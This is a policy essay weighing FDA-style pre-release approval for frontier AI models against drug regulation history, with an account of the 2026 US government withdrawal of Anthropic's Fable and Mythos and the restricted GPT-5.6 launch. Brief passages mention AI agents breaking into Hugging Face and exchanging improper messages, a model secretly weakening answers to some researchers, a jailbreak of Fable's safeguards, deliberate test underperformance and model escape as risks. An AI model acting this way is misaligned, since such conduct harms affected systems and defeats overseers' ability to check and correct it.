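Gieringer shares Peltzman's conclusion but finds serious weaknesses in the study. The decline began some months before the law took effect, and other countries had a similar one. Companies may have become more careful after thalidomide even without the law. Sales are also a poor measure of health, since Americans once spent heavily on worthless patent medicines, and the model rests on only 15 yearly observations. Peltzman partly answered the point about other countries. The United States introduced 1.13 times as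 many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. A later study by Steven Wiggins, using data from the 1970s, also found that regulation reduced new drugs by 60%. The law probably deprived patients of some good drugs, but 25 a year is likely too high an estimate.

Gieringer then estimated the effect of delay in lives instead of money. He took the fall in death rates from 1950 to 1977 for diseases such as high blood pressure, stroke and pneumonia, and asked medical experts how much of it was due to new drugs. From their answers he calculated that a one-year delay in all new drugs would lead to 37,000 to 76,000 American deaths per decade. For comparison, he estimated that thalidomide would have injured 10,000 to 19,000 people in the United States if the FDA had approved it. He admits that his estimate of deaths from delay may be too high, because doctors sometimes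 ignored good drugs for years after approval.

He also thinks the FDA was lucky with thalidomide. The drug's effect on the unborn did not appear in 13 of 22 later animal experiments, so more laboratory tests might have missed it. The agency learned of the danger because Europeans were already taking the drug. An American AI regulator usually couldn't count on a similar warning from abroad, since American companies release most of the leading models first. Holding a model back would produce evidence only if someone tested it in the meantime.

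### What happened when the FDA sped up

After Congress introduced user fees in 1992, the FDA had more staff and firm deadlines. Its average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) compared the value of getting drugs sooner with the harm from drugs that the agency later withdrew. It found that faster review saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even if the fees were to blame for every withdrawal and the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody, the loss would be about 56,000 years.

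The harm estimate relied on side effects that patients, doctors and companies had reported to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported, so the benefit of speed is less clear than it looks. One of the withdrawn drugs was Vioxx, an arthritis medicine that raised the risk of heart attacks. In 2005 David Graham, an FDA scientist, and several colleagues used medical records to estimate that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of those people died, as Graham's team assumed, and each lost 16 years, then Vioxx alone took more than 600,000 years of life. An FDA official dismissed the estimate as the product of a model and its assumptions. A slower review also might not have caught the problem. Still, one mistake about a popular product may have cancelled the gains from years of faster decisions.

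Faster approval has had better results in other cases. *Peltzman Revisited*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, finds that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits, and that easier market entry for generic drugs helped consumers more than it discouraged innovation.

The critics' other evidence about FDA delay is weaker. The 2026 essay says that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to go from discovery to registration, and contrasts this with AI models that "come and go in just 10-15 months". Research and trials take up most of those years, and companies would do some of that work without any regulator. The FDA's own review takes about a year or less. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance complains that the FDA approves about as many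 drugs as it did ten years ago although companies are testing many more. But the agency cannot approve a drug until someone applies, and most drugs fail in trials long before that.

A year would still be a very long time for an AI model. The hold on GPT-5.6 was much shorter. Lee (2026) reported it on 29 June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, and the hold ended in July.

### The right standard depends on the disease

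A drug trial can go wrong by passing a useless drug or failing a good one. Researchers usually design trials so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. With a fixed number of patients, a stricter limit makes more good drugs fail.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked what limit would do the least harm overall. They used American data on the burden of each disease to estimate the harm from each kind of mistake. In an earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explained that they also counted the harm to patients who receive a useless treatment during the trial, and that the calculation accounts for how many people are waiting for the result. The method then picks the trial size and limit with the lowest expected harm.

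For pancreatic cancer, the best limit was 23.9% to 27.8%, about ten times the usual one, because most patients die quickly and have little to lose from a drug that does nothing. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best limit was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than current practice. The 2015 version also gave 16.6% for cirrhosis and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. By this measure, the FDA is too cautious about some drugs and too lenient about others, so both its critics and its defenders can find support in the study.

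An AI regulator could also vary its standard, asking for modest evidence about a model that helps hospitals find flaws in their own software and much stronger evidence about one that can help design a virus. But the drug calculation relies on records of who falls ill and how long they live, and no comparable records exist for AI disasters.

Drugs and AI models also differ in who bears the risk. Gieringer would let patients take unapproved drugs after a clear warning, because he thinks people should decide for themselves how much risk to accept. That is reasonable when the drug may hurt only the person who takes it. But a warning on an AI model doesn't protect people if someone else uses the model to attack their hospital or power grid.

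### Why regulators fear approvals more than delays

When the FDA approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified and their families can testify before Congress, but people who die because it delayed a good drug rarely know that the drug existed. According to CEI, Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said he could not find "a single instance where a Congressional committee investigated the failure" to approve a drug, while hearings about approvals were too frequent to count. An official who wants to protect their career therefore asks for another study. Reason's *How To Restrain the A.I. Regulators* (2023) makes the same point about the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can avoid the risk of an accident by keeping a power plant from opening.

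This bias is real, but other pressures work against it. The 2026 essay itself describes a 1988 protest where more than 1,000 patients and activists gathered outside the FDA to demand access to experimental AIDS drugs. CEI calls AIDS an exception and credits the political strength of gay organisations. Since then, user fees have added deadlines, and drugs approved just before a deadline have tended to have more safety problems. The FDA also approved aducanumab against the advice of its own advisers, which an agency that feared approvals above all else would be unlikely to do.

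Delays to AI models would also be far easier to see. Developers announce models in advance, millions of customers wait for them, and the companies can afford lobbyists. An agency that delayed a popular model for six months would hear complaints daily. The people who would benefit from a delay are harder to identify, because nobody can tell whom a prevented cyberattack would have harmed. An AI regulator might therefore face more pressure to approve than the FDA does, at least until the first serious disaster.

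### When is a review worth the wait?

A simple calculation shows what the two sides need to agree on. A review is worth its cost when

(chance of disaster) × (share of disasters that review prevents) × (loss) > (months of delay) × (monthly benefit)

Suppose a review takes three months and the new model would bring society $2 billion of benefits a month. The delay costs $6 billion. Suppose also that a disaster would cost $1 trillion and that review would prevent half of such disasters. The review's expected saving is then $500 billion multiplied by the chance that this release leads to a disaster. That saving exceeds the cost of the delay if the chance is above 6/500, or 1.2%. These numbers are invented, and the break-even chance moves a lot when they change.

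| Change to the example | Break-even chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2% |
| Delay of 1 month | 0.4% |
| Delay of 12 months | 4.8% |
| Benefit of $500 million a month | 0.3% |
| Benefit of $10 billion a month | 6% |
| Review prevents 10% of disasters | 6% |
| Review prevents 90% of disasters | 0.67% |
| Loss of $100 billion | 12% |
| Loss of $10 trillion | 0.12% |

The formula also gives the longest delay worth accepting. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 and the other numbers stay the same, a review is worth $500 million, enough to justify a delay of about a week. If the worst possible disaster would cost less than $12 billion, a three-month review would cost more than it saved, even if disaster were certain.

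The monthly benefit has to be measured as the new model's extra value over what people can already use. When Anthropic withdrew Fable in June, its customers could still use its older models and its rivals' models. The 2026 essay warns that a delayed model could slow or stop progress across the economy, but that would be true only if the alternatives were much worse.

Repeated delays could add up, though. If developers can use a new model internally while the regulator reviews it, they can start building the next one on time, and the public stays about three months behind. If the rule also covers internal use, each generation may start three months late, which would put the public a year behind after four generations. The SAFE AI Act draft would cover internal use for good reason, since some accidents happen there, but this would lead to longer delays.

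If a regulator also wrongly refuses 5% of safe models, each of which would have been useful for a year, the expected loss is 5% of $24 billion, or $1.2 billion. This raises the break-even chance from 1.2% to about 1.4%.

The share of disasters that review would prevent is probably the hardest number to estimate. Current tests reveal little about rare failures, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before anyone had proposed to release the main model involved. If review would prevent one disaster in ten rather than half, the chance of disaster must be five times as high to justify it.

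People disagree most about how much would be lost in a disaster. If the assumed loss is large enough, even a tiny chance of disaster would justify years of delay, so the calculation would always favor delay and could not help in choosing a policy. The 2026 essay reasonably argues that any safety evaluation should count the benefits lost to delay, but it never estimates how likely a disaster is or how much would be lost, which the comparison also requires.

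### Which companies could afford the wait?

The critics expect approval to favour the biggest developers, who can hire lawyers and survive a delayed launch. CEI made the same complaint about the FDA, arguing that established drug firms know how to deal with the agency and can spread the cost over many products. Vice President JD Vance made the argument in Paris in February 2025, saying that restricting AI would unfairly benefit incumbents.

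A fee like the FDA's would be small next to the cost of training a frontier model. The wait for approval is the bigger problem. Google could rely on revenue from its other products for three months, but a start-up whose only product is under review would have to pay its staff and computing bills with no new revenue, and its investors may lose patience.

A threshold like the states' revenue test can protect most small companies, and a university that trains small models would fall well below the computing limit. The companies most at risk are those just large enough to count as frontier developers and those that face stricter tests because they publish their models' weights. Lawmakers might lower the threshold later, as training gets cheaper and smaller models become more capable.

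Delay can also hurt the leading company. If the best model waits three months for approval, rivals have three months to catch up, so a company in second place may support the rule.

Large companies' support for licensing made many people suspicious in 2023. Altman told the Senate that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was a good analogy. Reason reported that Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI, wanted licences for data centres as well. Economists had long warned that industries seek regulation to keep competitors out, an idea that Law, in a history of American food and drug regulation, traces to George Stigler in 1971 and Peltzman in 1976.

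That history should make lawmakers read a company's draft carefully, but it doesn't show that the policy is bad. The companies' views have also changed. OpenAI no longer asks for a government veto, and Anthropic's October draft would allow one only when disaster was imminent. If approval mainly benefited the leading companies, they would presumably be asking for more of it.

### How a regulator could be captured

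R Street argues that agencies that regulate a single industry are the most likely to serve that industry's interests, because the agency and the established firms both dislike disruption. Fees are one way this can happen. The FDA collects fees from many companies, so losing one has little effect on its budget. An AI regulator funded entirely by fees from five companies would get, on average, a fifth of its budget from each. If one of them stopped developing frontier models or moved abroad, the agency might have to lay off staff. Congress could avoid this by funding the agency from general taxes, or by setting each company's share by law and keeping the total constant if one leaves.

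A regulator would struggle to recruit experts, because the people who understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, and those companies pay far more than the government can. It would have to hire from the industry, and many of its staff would expect to go back. They might avoid offending a future employer, or think about risk the way their old colleagues do. Rules against moving straight to a regulated company would help, but they would also put off some of the best applicants. The FAA's experience with the 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on a manufacturer's staff to tell an agency what to check.

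R Street also doubts that AI needs its own agency. It says that judging an AI system in a car takes different knowledge from judging one in a bank, and that existing regulators already have both kinds. It warns that a single agency for all uses would become "a shadow legislator that would replace Congress". This objection is strong against Tutt's agency for algorithms, but much weaker against a regulator that examines only frontier models for the risk of biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, because those dangers come from the model itself and no transport or banking regulator is looking for them.

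The critics prefer voluntary testing, technical standards and quick responses to specific threats. Yet a tester that relies on voluntary cooperation has even more reason to please the companies, since any of them can stop cooperating. The risk of capture is therefore more a reason to design a regulator carefully than a reason to rely on cooperation. The charge that regulators are too afraid to approve anything is also in some tension with the charge that they do what the industry wants. Both can be true of an agency that is slow with newcomers and lenient with established companies, but critics should say which problem they expect to dominate.

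### What can approval do when open models are months behind?

If an American regulator refused to approve an American model, a foreign company could publish a similar one a few months later. The length of the gap depends on how it is measured. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

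*How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that used 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on the public questions or similar ones, so the private tests are probably a better guide to what a model can do in an unfamiliar task.

Models some months behind the most advanced ones can already do damage. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page carried a report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates.

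If review takes three months and the gap is four, an open model of similar ability may appear a month after the regulator has decided on the closed one. Someone who wanted to misuse the closed model could wait and use the open one instead. This lowers the share of disasters that review prevents in the break-even formula. Suppose review would catch half of the dangerous models, but four-fifths of the disasters it averted would happen later anyway with an open model. The share would fall from 50% to 10%, and the break-even chance would rise from 1.2% to 6%.

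But customers also lose less from a delay to the closed model if they can soon download an open one that is nearly as good. If the open model cut the closed one's average monthly benefit from $2 billion to $1 billion, the break-even chance would fall back to 3%.

The gap may also depend on American releases. Foreign developers can train their models partly on the outputs of stronger ones, but only when those models are available. Holding back a frontier model would therefore slow them, though nobody knows by how much.

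Approval in one country can only briefly delay the spread of a dangerous ability. The delay can give defenders time to find and fix flaws, and the 2026 essay also supports voluntary early access for them. A short delay helps less against biological weapons, because no one can develop and distribute a vaccine for an unknown virus in three months. An agreement with China and other countries would do more to reduce that danger than any American agency.

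Approval helps most with risks that arise inside the leading companies, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Having a competitor four months behind does not make it safer for OpenAI or Anthropic to run such a model today. But rules for those risks have to take effect before release.

### Would approval be a prior restraint on speech?

A prior restraint is a government order that blocks speech or publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume such orders violate the First Amendment. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government said publication would harm national security. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The 2026 essay argues that a drug-style approval process for tools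 that generate speech closely resembles an unconstitutional prior restraint.

The first question is whether a model or its output counts as speech. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) gives two reasons to think so. The Supreme Court has often held that Americans have a right to receive information, whatever its source. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it also protected the editorial choices of social media companies, which Barthold compares to a developer's choices about training data and guardrails. R Street similarly argues that if "code is speech", then so are algorithms.

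In 1999 a federal appeals court held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the government could not require a licence before a mathematician published encryption software. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a binding precedent. The withdrawn opinion relied partly on programmers reading source code to learn from one another. People use a model's billions of weights to make a machine work and don't read them for ideas, and the government has more freedom to regulate how a machine functions than to regulate speech.

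Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. This caution is sensible because whether weights count as speech could depend on how the model is released. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to study looks more like a publisher than one that sells access to a hosted service.

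Blocking a model because it could break into power stations would be regulating a dangerous ability, but a regulator that blocked one for spreading misinformation or giving the wrong political answers would be judging speech by its content, and would probably lose in court. R Street warns that compulsory audits could lead to this sort of political meddling. Statutes that limited the regulator to a few physical and digital dangers would be easier to defend than a general test of whether a model is "safe".

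No court appears to have decided, as of early December 2026, whether requiring approval before an AI model's release is a prior restraint. Several recent cases come near the question:

- In the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, a federal judge ruled for the company in late August, as Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, describes. The speech claim there was about retaliation, according to Reason's *Government Actions Against Anthropic Are 'Classic First Amendment Retaliation'* (2026), and did not concern a licence to release models.
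- A court found that California's law on disclosing training data probably does not violate the First Amendment, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported. It treated the disclosures as commercial speech, which the government may regulate more freely.
- A judge in Minnesota declined to suspend a law against AI tools that make fake nude images, and left xAI's First Amendment claim undecided, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

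Other cases could get closer. *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) reported a suit against the government over the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos. Some plaintiffs want judges to impose limits. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) describes a suit by four nonprofits to freeze frontier development at five companies. A company facing such an order could argue that it is a prior restraint, and the judge might then have to decide whether building a model is speech.

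Even if models are speech, some form of approval might be constitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down the procedure by which a state board approved films before cinemas could show them, but it explained what a lawful procedure would need. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen, and bear the burden of proving that the film is unprotected. The court must also rule promptly.

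These conditions are almost the reverse of drug approval, in which the company has to prove its case and must wait if the agency is late. If courts applied them to AI, the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would be hard to defend unless Congress added short deadlines and quick hearings. OpenAI's plan, under which a developer may release its model if the government misses the deadline, would be easier to defend. So would emergency powers like those in the FRONTIER Act, if the government had to justify each order to a judge within days. Such limits would also make it harder for officials to hold back a model to punish its maker.

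## What happened when the US government moved towards pre-release review in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government forced one company to withdraw its newest models and persuaded another to hold back a launch. No statute gave the government the power to approve AI models, and ten days before the withdrawal the president had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing scheme. This was the closest the United States had come to government control over model release, and the officials involved had almost no written rules to follow.

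### From the Mythos preview to an executive order

The change of course began with Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview in early April. People close to the administration disagreed about how much the model's hacking skills mattered. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former chief AI adviser to President Trump, suggested that Anthropic had a "boy who cried wolf" problem. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), took the danger more seriously and expected other developers' models to pose it soon. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, recounts both remarks in *Leviathan Waking*, a mid-June essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

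In late April Sacks praised OpenAI for releasing GPT-5.5 widely. He considered it about as capable as Mythos, and wrote that it "may be the first cyber model that defenders actually get to use".

The government already tested some models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024, and other large developers signed up in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before deployment, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Developers could release a model whatever CAISI found.

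On 6 May Kevin Hassett went much further, suggesting that AI models should be proven safe before release "just like an FDA drug". Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed the signing. PPC Land reports that the delay followed objections from industry and from Sacks. The draft, which Politico published on 22 May, would have given the government 90 days with a model. The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30 days and was voluntary.

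### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Most of the order concerns computer security. It directs agencies to strengthen federal systems and to form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. Section 3 deals with frontier models. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lays out this procedure:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The decision rests on classified tests of a model's skill at cyberattacks.
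2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore end when a limited preview begins. A company that followed every step could wait much longer than a month before its public launch.

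Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but it does not limit the powers that Congress has given agencies elsewhere, such as export controls, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers.

The order left out much of what drug law includes. The only danger it covered was cyberattacks. It set no score a model had to reach and did not require officials to explain an unfavourable finding. Its last section rules out any right a company could enforce in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order did not define a covered frontier model or provide new money. It also warns that developers might decline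 to take part, that 30 days might be too short to find the risks, and that a federal store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, called the order an important step but said voluntary frameworks were not enough. He wanted the government to have the power "to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk", as CGTN (2026) reported. Within ten days, the government showed it already had a way to block such releases.

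### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few partners for defensive work, while Fable 5 went to the public. The voluntary programme did not exist yet, since agencies had until 1 August to design it, but Anthropic had let outsiders attack Fable's safeguards before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private groups and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours on these attacks.

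At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. Kahn (2026) reported that it came from the Commerce Department and barred the company from giving either model to any foreign national, including those living in the United States. The directive also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut both models off for everyone that night.

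The two sides describe the cause differently. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the national security concern, and that the company had received only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic later tested the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the one piece of attack code in the Amazon report.

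A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Ball's account partly fits this. He writes that officials first demanded that Anthropic take the model down, but the company did not, for reasons he could not establish.

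Anthropic had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor. But its claim is specific, and other researchers with access to the report could check it using models that anyone can buy. The government published no evidence of its own, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials saw a danger that Anthropic missed or treated an ordinary weakness as an emergency.

Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so the directive did not forbid Americans to use Fable, but they lost access to it too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they could verify their users' nationality (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). But if a jailbreak makes a model dangerous, a nationality check would not stop an American criminal from using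 it.

### GPT-5.6 and the return of Fable

On 24 June, when OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked for a limited preview first, according to The Information. The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

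OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June with around 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Altman had told staff in a memo, quoted by The Decoder, that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI complied but wrote that it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government had approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

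The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable came back worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help writing a common industry standard. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a "fragile truce".

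GPT-5.6 followed on 9 July, after more testing by CAISI. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions.

Officials disagreed about what the government had done. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that it had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A week later a White House official denied that OpenAI had received any clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing the June order. The official was probably right about the law in the case of GPT-5.6, since OpenAI had agreed to a request, though it did so less than two weeks after Anthropic's withdrawal. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that a programme is "voluntary" only in name if the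 government punishes companies for not complying.

Fable was unavailable for about 19 days, and GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in preview. Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a second essay from late June, that even short delays worry developers because a company earns back a good part of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period lasts four months, a 13-day delay takes up about a tenth of it.

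Ball also predicted that the government would refuse every general release until it had a safety standard. This was too pessimistic, because both models reached the public before the programme's rules were ready. Officials agreed to the releases without a standard, and other developers could not tell from the decision what their own models would need for release.

### How the voluntary programme has worked since

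On 4 August several companies went to Washington to review the programme's draft framework. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it, so only companies invited to take part would know the details. The order had not required publication and had classified the tests themselves. Axios expected the framework to cover confidentiality, protection against theft by insiders, and ownership of the technology (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The Center for American Progress writes that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August.

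There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published test of hacking skills could help a developer train its model to do badly on purpose, and details of the attacks would help criminals. It is harder to see why the procedure should be secret. Drug companies know how long the FDA has to answer, what it may ask for and on what grounds it may refuse, even though the FDA keeps their trade secrets confidential.

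Smaller developers had particular reason to complain. Fortune (2026) found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". This could happen even if the test results did not favour the closed models, since outsiders cannot see them.

According to the same report, the model would stay in a high-security environment during the review, and the company's own employees would have limited access to it. This restriction could matter more than the 30-day limit, since it would extend the review to internal use and somewhat hinder developers that rely on their newest models for their own work.

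*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that members of Congress attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach that week. By late August the NSA had a leading role in the programme, and its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the deputy director did not name the participants. Without those names, outsiders cannot tell what share of frontier models the programme covers or whether any company has refused to join.

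CAISI, the civilian tester, had a difficult summer. Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Ball writes that senior officials fired a new head of the centre within days of their appointment, and that the other staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared. CAISI still tested GPT-5.6 and Fable's old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the only public source for this claim, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

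Because of this secrecy, the programme also produces little of the public evidence that drug approval does. A hospital that wants to know whether GPT-5.6 is safe to connect to its systems learns little from hearing that officials stopped objecting to the model.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

In September the administration tried a different approach. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed a two-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the administration's new name for all AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

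- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls again
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

The Accord covers several things the June order left out, including biological and chemical threats and models that break into computer systems without being asked. The controls apply during training, so they might have caught the improper messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged in May.

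But the Accord has no legal force. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Three months earlier, his administration had used export controls to take two models off the market.

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

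| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

None of these dates is a deadline for completing an audit. The order of the deadlines also means that a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The board committee could then review compliance before it has an audit to read. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement as referring to "minimum internal standards", which suggests that each company will write its own.

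The Accord still brings outside audits forward by about a year, since Illinois's requirement starts only in 2028. A company that signed a public promise and then hired no auditor would be easy to criticise, but criticism may be the only penalty. A company could also keep its promise by hiring a weak auditor.

### Ball's argument in *Leviathan Waking*

Ball begins his essay with an imaginary country that has drug companies but no FDA. One company warns that its new cancer drug can kill at a slightly higher dose, and it restricts sales. The startled government offers to review drugs before release and insists that taking part is voluntary. The company believes this and starts selling the drug more widely without a review. A few patients end up in hospital. The company says the benefits outweigh the harm, but the angry government bans the drug indefinitely. Within weeks the country has gone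 from hardly any regulation to a stricter regime than almost any expert would defend.

Ball compares the FDA's procedure with the way the government treated Anthropic. When the FDA refuses a drug, it must give statutory grounds and written reasons, and the company can appeal. In June 2026 Anthropic got a letter without reasons, and it had no published standard to meet. Ball says he is not calling for an FDA for AI and does not consider the FDA a perfect institution.

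The comparison is fair, but Fable was already on the market, so the closest match in drug law is the health secretary's power to suspend a drug immediately, not a refusal to approve one.

| | FDA refuses a new drug | Health secretary suspends a drug | The June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Listed in the statute | Imminent danger to public health | National security, with no details in the letter |
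| Hearing | Before the final refusal | Soon after the suspension | None promised |
| Who decides | FDA officials | The secretary in person | Commerce Department, after White House involvement |
| Way back to market | Supply the missing evidence | Win the hearing | Negotiate with officials |

The June directive differed from drug law because it came without a stated ground or a prompt chance to contest it. Its speed alone would not set it apart. Going to court is also harder, because the main export-control statute exempts decisions under it from most of the usual judicial review of federal agencies, although a company can still bring constitutional claims. But Anthropic had its model back in 19 days, and a formal appeal would almost certainly have taken longer. A company in good standing with officials might prefer a quick negotiation to a fair hearing, but the terms would then depend on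 that relationship.

Ball thinks elected politicians can judge whether a practice is fair, such as a feature of Fable that secretly weakened its answers to some AI researchers. But he thinks they are poorly placed to judge how serious a jailbreak is, because that takes technical knowledge and time. He argues that in June officials had little of either and already disliked the company concerned. An institution with its own experts and rules would stand between the politicians and the developers.

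Ball also blames Anthropic. The company was in a bitter dispute with the Department of War, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Ball calls it naïve to think that a company in that position could rely on the text of an executive order. He concludes that everyone at the frontier now needs explicit approval. It isn't clear how Anthropic could have got it. The company would have had to wait about eight weeks for the official programme to be set up, and government testers had already tried to break Fable's safeguards.

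### Does the episode count against government review?

Sacks's remarks are an argument for less review of any kind. If GPT-5.5 was about as dangerous as Mythos and did more good because defenders could use it, holding such models back mainly hurts defenders. Ball agrees with him about GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's finding that older models could reproduce the reported flaws is consistent with this view. But one narrow jailbreak of a heavily guarded model is weak evidence of what Mythos could do without safeguards. The administration Sacks had advised was not persuaded, and two months after he praised GPT-5.5's wide release, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies.

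Other critics see the episode as proof that officials will use review against their political opponents. The Center for American Progress describes the export controls as an implicit threat to every future frontier model and warns of executive overreach. The administration had a motive, because Anthropic had fought it over military contracts, export policy and state AI laws, and Ball notes that the company supports Democratic candidates. Anthropic also received a legal order, while OpenAI received a request.

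The evidence is mixed, however. The original complaint came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. The government also restricted OpenAI's model within two weeks, although it was on much better terms with OpenAI. There is also an innocent explanation for the difference in treatment, since Fable was already public and GPT-5.6 was not. Two cases are too few to settle the question. If the government had given written reasons, a judge or a journalist could have compared them with the evidence and with the treatment of other companies.

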